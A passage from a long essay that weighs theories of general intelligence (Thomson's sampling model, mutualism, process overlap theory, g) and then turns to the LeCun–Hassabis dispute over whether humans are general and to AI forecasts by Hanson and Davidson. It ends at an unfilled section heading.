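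If the mind has N elements and two tests use shares p₁ and p₂, the tests use p₁N and p₂N elements. The chance that both use any given element is p₁ × p₂, so we expect them to share p₁p₂N. As with the dice, we divide the shared number by the square root of the product of the two totals:

r₁₂ = p₁p₂N ÷ √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

The size of the mind cancels out. Thomson's example has 108 elements and four tests.

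| Test | Elements used | Share | Correlation with test 2 | With test 3 | With test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5/6 | 0.745 | 0.645 | 0.527 |
| 2 | 72 | 4/6 | | 0.577 | 0.471 |
| 3 | 54 | 3/6 | | | 0.408 |
| 4 | 36 | 2/6 | | | |

Tests 1 and 2, for instance, should share 5/6 × 4/6 × 108 = 60 elements, so their correlation should be 60 ÷ √(90 × 72) = 0.745. The tetrad equation also holds, since 0.645 × 0.471 and 0.527 × 0.577 both equal 0.304. These products always match because each equals √(p₁p₂p₃p₄).

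A psychologist who saw only these correlations would calculate g loadings from 0.91 for test 1 down to 0.58 for test 4, each equal to the square root of the share of elements that the test uses. On these figures, g would seem to explain 83 percent of the variation in test 1. Yet a person's strength in each element is independent of their strength in the others, and only about ten of the 108 elements help with all four tests.

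These are expected values, and any actual draw will differ a little. With 108 elements, the number that tests 1 and 2 share typically varies by about two, which changes their correlation by about 0.02, but with many thousands of elements the variation hardly matters.

The share of variance that g explains also can't show whether g is one ability or many. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, points out that any set of measurements that all correlate positively must have a general factor, as a matter of algebra. Shalizi generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor described 47 percent of the variance, which is within the usual range for g in real tests.

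In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to measure separate "primary" abilities, but his tests of them still correlated positively. So the essay's other suggestion, that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists make them that way, can't be the whole explanation.

### Are the elements only g in pieces?

Spearman objected that, under Thomson's model, two highly correlated tests would each have to use nearly the whole mind. In the example, a correlation of 0.745 does require shares of five-sixths and four-sixths. Thomson answered that similar tests may draw on the same region of the mind, using much of that region but not much of the whole. Spearman's own theory needed a similar change, because in larger and more varied sets of tests, verbal tests correlate with each other more than one common factor allows. Psychologists now add narrower factors below g to account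 for this.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, raises a more serious objection. He argues that an element that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, and that Thomson has merely cut g into small parts and renamed the loadings. He adds that hard problems often have steps that depend on one another, and that the model doesn't explain how the mind would organise thousands of independent elements to solve them.

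He is right that this is a model of test scores and not of thinking. But it matters whether g is one thing or a total of many separate things, as a family's wealth is the total value of its house, shares and other possessions. In Thomson's model, someone's strength in one half of the elements doesn't predict their strength in the other half, and there need not be any single change in the brain that would improve every element.

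Thomson wavered over whether a general factor exists. In an obituary of Spearman he wrote that there probably was one, and the 1950 edition of his own book was conciliatory, but according to Tredoux the last edition, published a year later, dropped the concessions. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived discussion of his theory. *Measuring mental capacity* then compared it with Spearman's and found the two statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests that the detailed spread of people's scores might distinguish the models even though correlations can't, but this is only a proposal.

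### Mutualism

Thomson's elements don't affect one another. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) suggests that separate abilities become correlated because they help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what her teacher explains, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out the meaning of new words. This is called mutualism, biologists' term for species benefiting one another. *Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) treats it as a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to describe how such species affect each other's numbers.

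In the model each ability grows fast at first and then levels off. With only two abilities, they level off at

x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁,

where K is the level an ability would reach alone and m is the strength of the help it gets from the other. If K₁ is 100, K₂ is 80 and m is 0.25, the child ends up at 128 and 112. Now suppose that K₁ and K₂ vary equally among children but are unrelated. The final abilities will still correlate at 2m ÷ (1 + m²), which is 0.47 here, although nothing affected both from the start.

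Mutualism predicts that a gain in one ability will lead to a later gain in another, while a single fixed cause does not. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found this pattern in 2017 among 785 people aged 14 to 24. Those with better vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning over the next year and a half, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. In 2019 they found much the same in a smaller group of children aged six to eight.

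Mutualism in its simplest form also predicts that abilities will correlate weakly in very young children and more strongly later, as the help accumulates. But in 2014 Gilles Gignac compared results from standard test batteries across the lifespan and found that g was about as strong in small children as in adults.

Recent work hasn't settled whether mental abilities reinforce each other. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid reasoning and the ability to learn associations do. They asked whether a child who was above her own usual level in one ability was later above her usual level in the other. A reply, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, used simulated data to argue that this result doesn't establish a causal effect. A third influence, such as a good teacher or an illness,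 could also raise or lower both abilities. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* (2025) criticizes many studies in this field for testing children only twice or using small or unrepresentative samples.

If abilities strengthen one another, as mutualism claims, training one should improve the rest, but far transfer from working-memory training is close to zero. A defender can answer that a few weeks of practice on one task improves a narrow skill rather than a whole ability. Even if the practice raised one ability by four points, the other would gain only one point in the example above, and perhaps not for years. The broad gains from a year of school fit the theory better.

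### Process overlap theory

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) returned to Thomson's idea of shared elements but was more specific about what they are. Some are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, and almost every test uses several of them. Others handle only one kind of material, such as words or shapes. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) describes g as the result of tests using overlapping sets of these processes. Burgoyne (2022) notes that the processes limited to one kind of material explain why similar tests form clusters, which Thomson's random draws do not explain.

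The theory also differs from Thomson's in that strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another. To solve a spatial puzzle, a person must succeed at both the executive part and the spatial part, so the chance of solving it is the chance of succeeding at one part multiplied by the chance of succeeding at the other. The table shows two people with the same special abilities: each would succeed at the verbal part 90 percent of the time and the spatial part 60 percent.

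| Chance of success at the executive part | Verbal items solved | Spatial items solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 36 percent | 24 percent | 12 points |
| 95 percent | 86 percent | 57 percent | 29 points |

Weak executive processes hold down a person's scores on both tests and hide most of the difference between the person's special abilities. The theory therefore predicts that tests will correlate more strongly among less able people. A single cause with the same influence at every level of ability would not produce this pattern. The prediction matches Spearman's law of diminishing returns, but the evidence for that law is mixed, so the match is only moderate support for the theory.

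Kovacs and Conway have also simulated test scores from their model, which contains no single general ability, and found that a standard model with g at the top fits the scores. Kovacs and Conway (2019) regard an IQ score as an index of several abilities, not a measure of one. In their view, it resembles a cost-of-living index, which exists only because someone has combined many prices, rather than a thermometer reading, which measures something that exists apart from the reading.

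The psychologist Linda Gottfredson argued that process overlap theory supports g theory in her reply, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). If a few executive processes limit people on nearly every difficult task, they explain much of what Spearman wanted g to explain. The remaining disagreement is whether there is one such process or several, and whether they vary independently.

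### The defence of g

Defenders of a single cause point out that g hardly depends on the choice of tests. Jensen (1986), in *g*, reports that g factors from quite different batteries correlate highly if each battery has enough varied tests, and *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) makes the same point. In the best-known check, from 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave three batteries to 436 adults and found that the g factors correlated at 0.99 or more.

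This rules out the idea that g is an accident of one set of puzzles, but Thomson's model predicts the same result. Suppose two batteries of ten tests have no tests in common, and each test draws on a random half of the elements. The total scores from the two batteries would correlate at 0.91. The g factors, which leave out what is specific to each test, would correlate almost perfectly. Two large random samples from the same set of elements will look alike, as two large opinion polls do.

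Defenders also cite genetic correlations, which measure how far the same genetic differences are associated with two traits. If vocabulary and reasoning were wholly separate, we might expect different genes to affect them. In a 2021 study of seven cognitive tests in UK Biobank, a large British health study, Javier de la Fuente and colleagues found that a general genetic factor accounted for 58 percent of the genetic variation in the tests on average.

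But tests that share elements will also share the genes that affect those elements. If every element in Thomson's example were equally heritable and had its own genes, the genetic correlation between tests 1 and 2 would be 0.745, the same as the ordinary correlation. Under mutualism, a gene that directly affects only vocabulary will also become associated with reasoning, because a better vocabulary helps reasoning grow. Shalizi's essay concludes that heritability doesn't distinguish one cause from many.

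The usefulness of g as a predictor is also consistent with both a single general ability and many separate ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that g predicts health and educational attainment as well as job performance. Ree and Earles found that specific abilities added almost nothing to g in predicting success in 82 Air Force courses. If each course, like each test, draws on a random share of Thomson's elements, the best predictor of success will be the total number of strong elements a person has, which a general test score estimates.

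Brain injuries could be better evidence, because they remove some abilities and leave others. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men who had lost most of their grammar. They could no longer reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but they could still do arithmetic in which the order of the numbers mattered. Arithmetic therefore doesn't depend on an intact capacity for grammar. This is hard to reconcile with the mind having only one capacity, but it is compatible with what most defenders of g now believe, that the mind has a general capacity and several special ones.

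*The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*, a 2025 study of 253 people, found that skill with faces had a loading of 0.49 on g. Even this seemingly specialised skill overlaps with general ability, but the two share only 24 percent of their variance. Under any of these theories, an excellent mathematician could still fail to recognise his acquaintances, as people said von Neumann did.

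### What "one capacity" means in each model

The learnability claim could be true whichever model is right. Suppose aptitude for a profession draws on half of Thomson's elements. If scores follow a bell curve, a person at the 99th percentile for the whole set of elements has a 1 percent chance of being below average in aptitude for that profession. If a single g instead explains half of the variation in aptitude, the chance is also 1 percent for a person at the 99th percentile of g.

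| Model | What g is | What "one capacity" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | A property of the person that affects every mental task | One capacity, literally |
| Thomson | A total of many independent elements | A large stock of separate elements, many of them useful in any given field |
| Mutualism | The result of abilities helping one another to grow | Separate abilities that have developed together |
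| Process overlap | An index of several executive and special processes | A few processes that limit most tasks |

The models give different reasons why an able person might fail. In Thomson's model, the brilliant physicist would fail as a barrister only if law happened to need many of the elements she lacks, which is less likely the more elements law uses. Under process overlap, one weak special process could stop her however strong her executive processes were, and her overall IQ might not reveal the weakness. Under mutualism, her mathematical ability helped her verbal ability grow over the years, so a test at age five would have been a poor guide to the range of her abilities.

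Only the single-cause model leads to the conclusion in the form its supporters usually intend, but the correlations between tests don't favour that model over the others. To show that it is right, researchers would have to find something in the brain that varies from person to person as one unit and affects every kind of thinking. Until they do, the wide range of things very able people can do is at most weak evidence for a single capacity.

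## Are humans general at all? The LeCun–Hassabis dispute

According to the single-capacity conclusion, human intelligence can be applied to any subject. If so, any subject that can be learned at all should be learnable by at least some people. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about this in public at the end of 2025.

### The exchange of December 2025

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. In an interview published on 15 December 2025 as *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he said there was "no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence and humans are highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk he gave in Paris in February 2025, in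 which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) a misnomer for the same reason.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X a week after the podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him saying that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He wrote that brains are "extremely general". Elon Musk added that "Demis is right".

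General intelligence, in this sense, is the ability to learn a very wide range of tasks, while universal intelligence is the ability to do well at every possible task. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it meets. LeCun replied that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, but he insisted that humans are extremely specialised and offered a calculation to prove it.

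### Counting the functions

The calculation concerns functions that output yes or no. Two inputs, each either on or off, have four combinations. A function can output yes or no for each combination, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible functions. Three inputs have eight combinations and 256 possible functions. In general, n inputs have 2^n combinations and 2^(2^n) possible functions, where ^ means "to the power of".

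LeCun applied this to the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he treated each as either on or off. Detecting whether a cat is in view is then one function of those million inputs.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Possible images | 2^1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 |
| Possible functions | 2^(number of images) | about 2^(10^301,030) |
| Bits needed to describe a brain's connections | 10^14 synapses × 32 bits | 3.2 × 10^15 |
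| Functions a brain could represent | 2^(number of bits) | at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) |

The arithmetic is right, and the brain can represent only a tiny fraction of the functions. The 32 bits per synapse are a guess, but the fraction would still be negligible if the figure were a thousand times larger. When LeCun made an earlier version of the argument in a 2019 interview (*Yann LeCun*, AI Podcast), he mistakenly gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of images. If that were the number of functions, the brain could represent all of them and the argument would fail.

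Even the correct version of the calculation can't distinguish a person from a chimpanzee or from any AI system, because any physical learner is "ridiculously specialized", as LeCun put it in 2019. A brain with 3.2 × 10^15 bits can't represent every function of 52 inputs, because a full table of answers for 52 inputs has 4.5 × 10^15 entries. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could hold at most about 10^120 bits, and a computer that used them all would have too few for 399 inputs.

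It also treats two functions as different when they disagree only about images that nobody will ever see. A person who took in ten images a second for 100 years would see about 3 × 10^10 of them. Storing a yes or no for each takes one bit, so LeCun's imaginary brain has about 100,000 times the storage needed to hold any pattern of answers. Real brains can't memorise like that, but the limit LeCun calculated isn't the reason.

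### Most functions have nothing to learn

Learning means getting the right answer in new cases. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers for three of the four combinations of two yes-or-no inputs. Two of the 16 possible functions fit what she has seen, and they give opposite answers for the fourth combination. If every function is equally likely, she can do no better than guess.

This is a small example of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in 1997. Any two methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. So every other system also fails at nearly all the functions in LeCun's count, just as humans do.

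LeCun could answer that these functions look random only to us. In the 2019 interview he suggested that the molecules of a gas might move in strongly structured ways that people are not "wired to perceive". That may be true of some things in nature, but it can't be true of most functions, because there are too few short descriptions. In any language, human or machine, fewer than one function in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than its full table of answers.

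*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that the theorem gives every problem equal weight, whereas the problems that arise in our universe, with its particular laws of physics, are a special selection. The paper also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that the laws of physics tend to produce simple patterns, which make the world easier to learn. For example, things mostly affect their neighbours.

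Even universal intelligence, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007, doesn't give every problem equal weight. (Legg later founded DeepMind with Hassabis.) Their formula is

universal intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V,

where V is the reward an agent can expect in an environment and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for only 1/1,024 as much. An agent could therefore score well while failing at nearly everything in LeCun's count. Nobody has calculated a human's score, because no general method can find K.

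### The scrambled optic nerve

A better question is how many of the tasks people cannot learn have some structure, and LeCun has a stronger example of such a task. He imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but neighbouring points in the scene would end up far apart in the visual cortex, where cells connect mainly to nearby cells. LeCun thinks there is "no way in hell" that the child would learn to see as well as other people.

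A machine could learn this task. Fibres from neighbouring points tend to be on or off together, so a program can work out which fibres belong side by side. In 2007, Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used this approach to recover the layout of shuffled images.

Nobody has tested LeCun's prediction about people. In the nearest experiment, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected fibres from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. They reported in 2000 that the animals could see with that part, though less sharply. The cortex is evidently quite adaptable, but the fibres had kept roughly their original order.

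Even if LeCun is right that human vision is specialised, human thought may be less specialised. An adult left unable to see by a scrambled optic nerve might still understand what was wrong and write a program to fix it.

### Turing machines and a human lifetime

Hassabis's main argument for generality comes from the theory of computing. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. One version, the universal machine, can carry out any computation that any computer can. Hassabis wrote that a general system of this kind could learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines.

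A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow a Turing machine's rules. LeCun conceded this in his reply but said that for most problems the person would be hopelessly inefficient. Yampolskiy suggests making the objection precise by asking whether a person could finish a problem in a very long life of 120 years. At one step a second for 16 hours a day, a person could complete about 2.5 billion steps in that time. An ordinary computer processor does that many in about a second, so a job that takes it a minute would take a person dozens of such lifetimes.

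Perfect chess is also computable in principle, since the game has a finite number of positions. But there are roughly 5 × 10^44, too many for Carlsen or any computer to work through.

Carrying out a computation is also different from learning. A clerk could produce a weather forecast by following the right rules by hand, without learning any meteorology. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that no single program can learn every computable function from examples, however much time and data it has. So Hassabis's claim can be true only if the learner is sometimes given the rules instead of always having to discover them.

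Turing's kind of generality isn't rare, either. A row of cells that switch on and off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours can carry out any computation, given a suitable rule and enough room. Such a row can't learn law, so we need another explanation of why people can and how long it takes them.

### Carlsen and the 747

On the podcast, LeCun said of humans at chess, "We suck". He blamed the brain's small memory, which keeps players from searching far through the tree of possible moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that humans "could have invented chess in the first place", as well as science and the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

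LeCun returned to chess in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They dispute the argument that humans are general because they can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. Their example of the limit of what specialising can achieve is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen loses to programs that are not hard to write, so he is good at chess only "with respect to human performance levels". They conclude that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address" but cannot adapt to many others at a high level.

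Carlsen's case concerns how well humans can play chess, not how many different things they can learn. Someone who could reach a useful standard at every task, but never match a computer, would still be general in Hassabis's sense.

Echolocation, the paper's other example, has the same weakness. In 2021 Liam Norman and colleagues reported that 26 blind and sighted people had learned in ten weeks to judge the size and orientation of objects from the echoes of their own mouth clicks, though not nearly as well as bats can.

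The claim about evolution also fits badly with Hassabis's examples, since humans didn't evolve to do calculus or design a wing. Goldfeder and his co-authors could reply that both draw on older skills, such as planning and picturing shapes. But if the evolved range includes calculus, it is hard to say what it leaves out.

The 747 is weak evidence about individuals, though. Tens of thousands of people built the first one, using several centuries of earlier science, and each needed to know only a small part of the work. A list of human inventions also leaves out anything humans cannot think of, just as a list of polymaths leaves out people who failed in a second field. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* makes the same point: "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

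### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and his co-authors want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. They define it as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system learns something new, which is close to Carroll's definition of aptitude as the time a pupil needs to learn a task.

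They prefer learning speed because a definition based on performance needs an ever-growing list of tests. But measuring speed also requires a list of tasks. If one system learns law faster and another learns surgery faster, their ranking depends on how many tasks of each kind the tester includes. The paper doesn't settle what makes a task useful, but suggests economic value or social agreement as possible standards.

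The new goal is also at least as broad as AGI. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" show, including those of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). A superhuman adaptable system would have to be able to surpass humans at all of these and also learn other things.

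Goldfeder and his co-authors would answer that no single model has to do everything. They expect the best results from many specialised parts, and write that the AI that folds our proteins should not fold our laundry. One of their reasons is that a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but someone who learns statistics once can use it in both psychology and medicine. How much tasks have in common is a factual question, and the transfer experiments suggest that people often fail to use what two tasks share.

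### Yampolskiy's impossible tasks

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had already argued in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that humans are not general. The paper opens with LeCun's remark that human intelligence is "nowhere near general". Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By that definition, a single task that a machine can learn and no human can is enough to show that humans are not general.

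His examples include reconstructing a face from a recording of a voice, working out a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. He takes two more from Chollet, multiplying ten-digit numbers and thinking in four dimensions.

Programs can do all of these, but it is harder to know that no human could learn them, since hardly anyone has spent years trying. Yampolskiy mentions in a footnote that people have memorised 100,000 digits of π, which few would have thought possible. In 2009 Michael Ambinder and colleagues found that some volunteers could judge distances and angles in four-dimensional figures after practising in virtual reality. Still, one sound example is enough for his argument, and a task that requires billions of calculations in a few seconds would be one.

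Yampolskiy's conclusion applies to people without computers. Professionals can use tools, so an accountant who can't multiply ten-digit numbers in her head is no less competent. Yampolskiy also uses "general" to mean something much closer to what Hassabis calls "universal". Hassabis caused some of the confusion, because a system that could learn "anything computable" would come close to meeting Yampolskiy's definition.

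### Deutsch's universal explainers

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. His argument also starts from computing. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the thinking of an alien or an AI, and a human with enough paper or machinery can carry out the same computation. So, he argues, other minds may be faster or have more memory, but they can't have a kind of thought that is closed to us.

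Deutsch thinks universality arrives suddenly. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position can express any number. He believes human minds crossed a similar threshold and the minds of other animals did not.

The mathematician Richard Hamming, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought otherwise. He wrote that since dogs smell odours we can't, we shouldn't be surprised if "there are thoughts we cannot think". Deutsch's supporters can reply that people discovered infrared light and built cameras to detect it, even though they can't see it.

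This reply works when an instrument can turn something unfamiliar into something a person can grasp. But suppose the shortest proof of a theorem fills a billion pages. A mathematician could check any line, and a computer could check them all, but nobody would understand why the theorem was true the way people understand a short proof. Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from running a program to understanding. He accepts that nobody yet knows how human creativity works, so nobody can show that it could reach every explanation.

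Like Bloom's view of schooling, his view would mean that practically everyone could in principle learn almost any demanding job, but it doesn't predict who could qualify in the usual time.

### Words and facts

LeCun's dislike of the word "general" doesn't mean he thinks machines can't match people. At Davos in January 2026, he said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence and that a different approach was needed. Hassabis thought one or two more breakthroughs might be enough. By May, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Hassabis believed AGI was possible within five years. LeCun was arguing that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without earlier training. They still disagreed about how to build such a machine, and new definitions could not settle that because it is a question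 of fact.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Should "general" mean as broad as a human? | Words | Agreeing on a definition |
| Can humans learn every possible function? | None, since Hassabis accepts that finite systems must specialise | Already settled by mathematics |
| Are there useful tasks that a machine could learn but no human could, even with tools? | Fact | Finding one and showing why people fail |
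| Is the range of tasks humans can learn wide or narrow? | Partly words, because it depends on which tasks one counts | Testing people on tasks chosen in advance |
| Do specialised systems beat a single broad one? | Fact | Building both with the same resources |

How the dispute affects the single-capacity conclusion depends on what the word "any" covers in it. If "any" covers every subject that humans already study, LeCun's examples don't contradict it. If it covers everything a machine could learn, the conclusion is almost certainly false for people working without tools and unproven for people with them.

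Even if Hassabis is entirely right, it doesn't follow that human breadth comes from one capacity. LeCun and his co-authors call the brain "a system of systems", and Hassabis could accept that description without retracting anything he said about the brain's generality.

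## One mind for every job: AI forecasts and the record of language models

Anyone who forecasts a world of machine workers has to decide how many different minds all the jobs would require. If one very able mind could learn any job, a company would need to build only one such machine and could copy it. Some forecasters assume almost exactly this, and they base their idea of a versatile mind on human beings. Researchers can now compare that idea with the test results of language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text.

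### Hanson's emulated workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that engineers will one day scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a fast computer. He calls the result an em, short for emulation. An em would have the same mental habits as the person it came from. An employer could train one em for a job and then make a million trained copies.

Robin Hanson expects most ems, or emulated human minds, to be copies of "the best few hundred humans" (*Q&A with Robin Hanson*, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy). In his book *The Age of Em*, most wages go to 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. Competition keeps the number small. Today, a firm can't hire the best tax lawyer in the country if she already works elsewhere, so slightly worse lawyers find work too. If firms could run a copy of her for little more than the cost of the computer,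 few would pay for anyone else.

This forecast assumes much less than the claim that the smartest people could learn almost any demanding job. Suppose each of 300 people could master only 2 percent of jobs, chosen at random. The chance that none of them could master a particular job is 0.98^300, or about 0.2 percent, so together they could do nearly all jobs even though each is a narrow specialist.

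Hanson also selects people for more than intellect. He expects successful ems to be gritty and conscientious as well as smart, and perhaps to work 12 hours a day. Galton's idea of ability likewise included zeal and industry. Hanson allows for differences between minds, but according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, he thinks up to a thousand originals would supply all the variation the em economy needs.

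### Copies of von Neumann

A more extreme version of the idea uses a single original. In an online discussion of human-level AI, one participant imagined billions of copies of John von Neumann, whose own work stayed mostly within mathematics and its applications. Suppose a copy of him at age 25 wants to build a chemical factory. He makes a dozen more copies. One spends a few months learning chemical engineering, another learns accounting and a third learns industrial automation, and then they plan the factory together. (The example is a lenient one, since the real von Neumann had a degree in chemical engineering.)

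The other participant objected that identical von Neumanns would be of little use until they had retrained, and that groups of people outperform individuals because their members specialise and think differently. The first replied that able people learn new things on the job. Von Neumann died before the database language SQL existed, the first participant said, but he would surely have learned it quickly. And if he turned out to be naturally bad at something, developers could train a new system with a different design.

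Copies can specialise by studying different subjects, but they all start with the same aptitudes. Suppose an engineer who checks a design misses one flaw in ten. If two such engineers make unrelated mistakes, they will both miss only one flaw in a hundred. Two copies of one engineer with the same training may overlook the same flaws, so the second check may add little. Copies who had learned different trades would do better, but if von Neumann really was poor at picturing shapes, every copy of him would start with that weakness.

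One person can't learn every profession because a working life is too short. But a mind that can learn any profession and copy itself can have each copy learn a different one, so that together they learn them all in the time the longest one takes. This works only if the original could succeed in every profession, including those that suit it least, and nobody has tested whether a person could.

### Davidson's compute gap

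Tom Davidson used differences between people to estimate how suddenly AI might transform the economy. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates how much more computation developers would need to train an AI that could do all cognitive tasks than to train one that could do 20 percent of them, weighted by what people earned from each task in 2020. He measured this in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computation. In his summary for the charity Open Philanthropy, his best guess was 10,000 times as much, and he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

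One of his arguments is based on brain size. People with brains 10 percent larger score about 4.5 IQ points higher on average. To make a brain ten times larger, one has to increase it by 10 percent about 24 times, because

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.1 = 24.2.

At 4.5 points each time, this comes to about 110 IQ points, the distance from 45 to 155. Davidson judged intuitively that someone with an IQ of 45 could do less than a fifth of economically valuable tasks, and someone with an IQ of 155 could do nearly all of them. If an AI gains as much from size as a brain does, a model ten times larger would cross that gap. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so training a model ten times larger takes 100 times the compute. Davidson also tried other assumptions.

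| IQ range to cross | If compute grows with the square of size | If compute grows in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 155 | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |
| 70 to 125 | 10 times as much | About 3 times as much |

A smaller gap would take less time to cross. In a simple calculation that left out AI's help with AI research, Davidson estimated that crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about eight years, while crossing a gap of two would take two or three. When he included that help and his uncertainty about the other figures, his median estimate was about three years.

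The brain-size argument is weak. A gain of 4.5 IQ points for a 10 percent larger brain implies a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, if brain volumes have a standard deviation of about 10 percent. Brain size would then account for only 9 percent of the variation in IQ, and might not cause all of that. The calculation also goes far beyond the data, because nobody has a brain ten times the normal size. Davidson admits in his summary that he was "extrapolating heroically".

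The IQ figures are guesses too. The American armed forces turn away applicants below the 10th percentile, or an IQ of about 81, so their records can't show what share of work someone with an IQ of 45 could learn. At the other end, Davidson assumed that someone with an IQ of 155 could do nearly everything, which is an ambitious version of the claim that the smartest people could learn almost any demanding job.

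Davidson himself recognised a further problem with comparing machines to people. Someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers mentally, but a calculator can. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explained the report to general readers, adds that AI could already write well-spelled essays that such a person could not. A machine may therefore do a fifth of all tasks long before it resembles a person who can, which makes the gap wider than the human comparison suggests. For this reason, Davidson raised his estimate based on human brains to two or three orders of magnitude. He inferred a gap of about five orders of magnitude from language models, which needed very different amounts of compute to do well on different tests.

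His forecast doesn't depend on a single capacity either. He counts a collection of narrow systems as AGI if together they can do all the tasks, and he thinks his model fits such a collection better than one versatile machine. A single capacity would mainly affect how quickly things change. If one ability limited performance on every task, improving it would make AI useful almost everywhere at about the same time.

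### How wide is the human range?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that because human brains are nearly identical in design, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds. An AI that reached the bottom of the human range might therefore soon pass the top. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that the human range is wide, at least compared with the range of ability below it.

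Some of the evidence compares people in the same field. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one round of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But the contest is designed to separate the very best, so most entrants score close to zero and the scores exaggerate the difference in mathematical ability.

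The time machines took to improve at games is better evidence. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. A checkers program could challenge a good amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994. In these games, at least, the gap between ordinary and outstanding play was large, though AI Impacts warns that board games may be unusual.

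A wide range of human ability suggests that AI would need much more compute to cross it, but Davidson's figures for differences in brain size between people suggest that it would need only a little more.

AI Impacts thinks we can infer little about AI from either the variation between people or the similarity of their brains. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if it were extremely hard to improve on the human brain. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better.

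### A common factor across models

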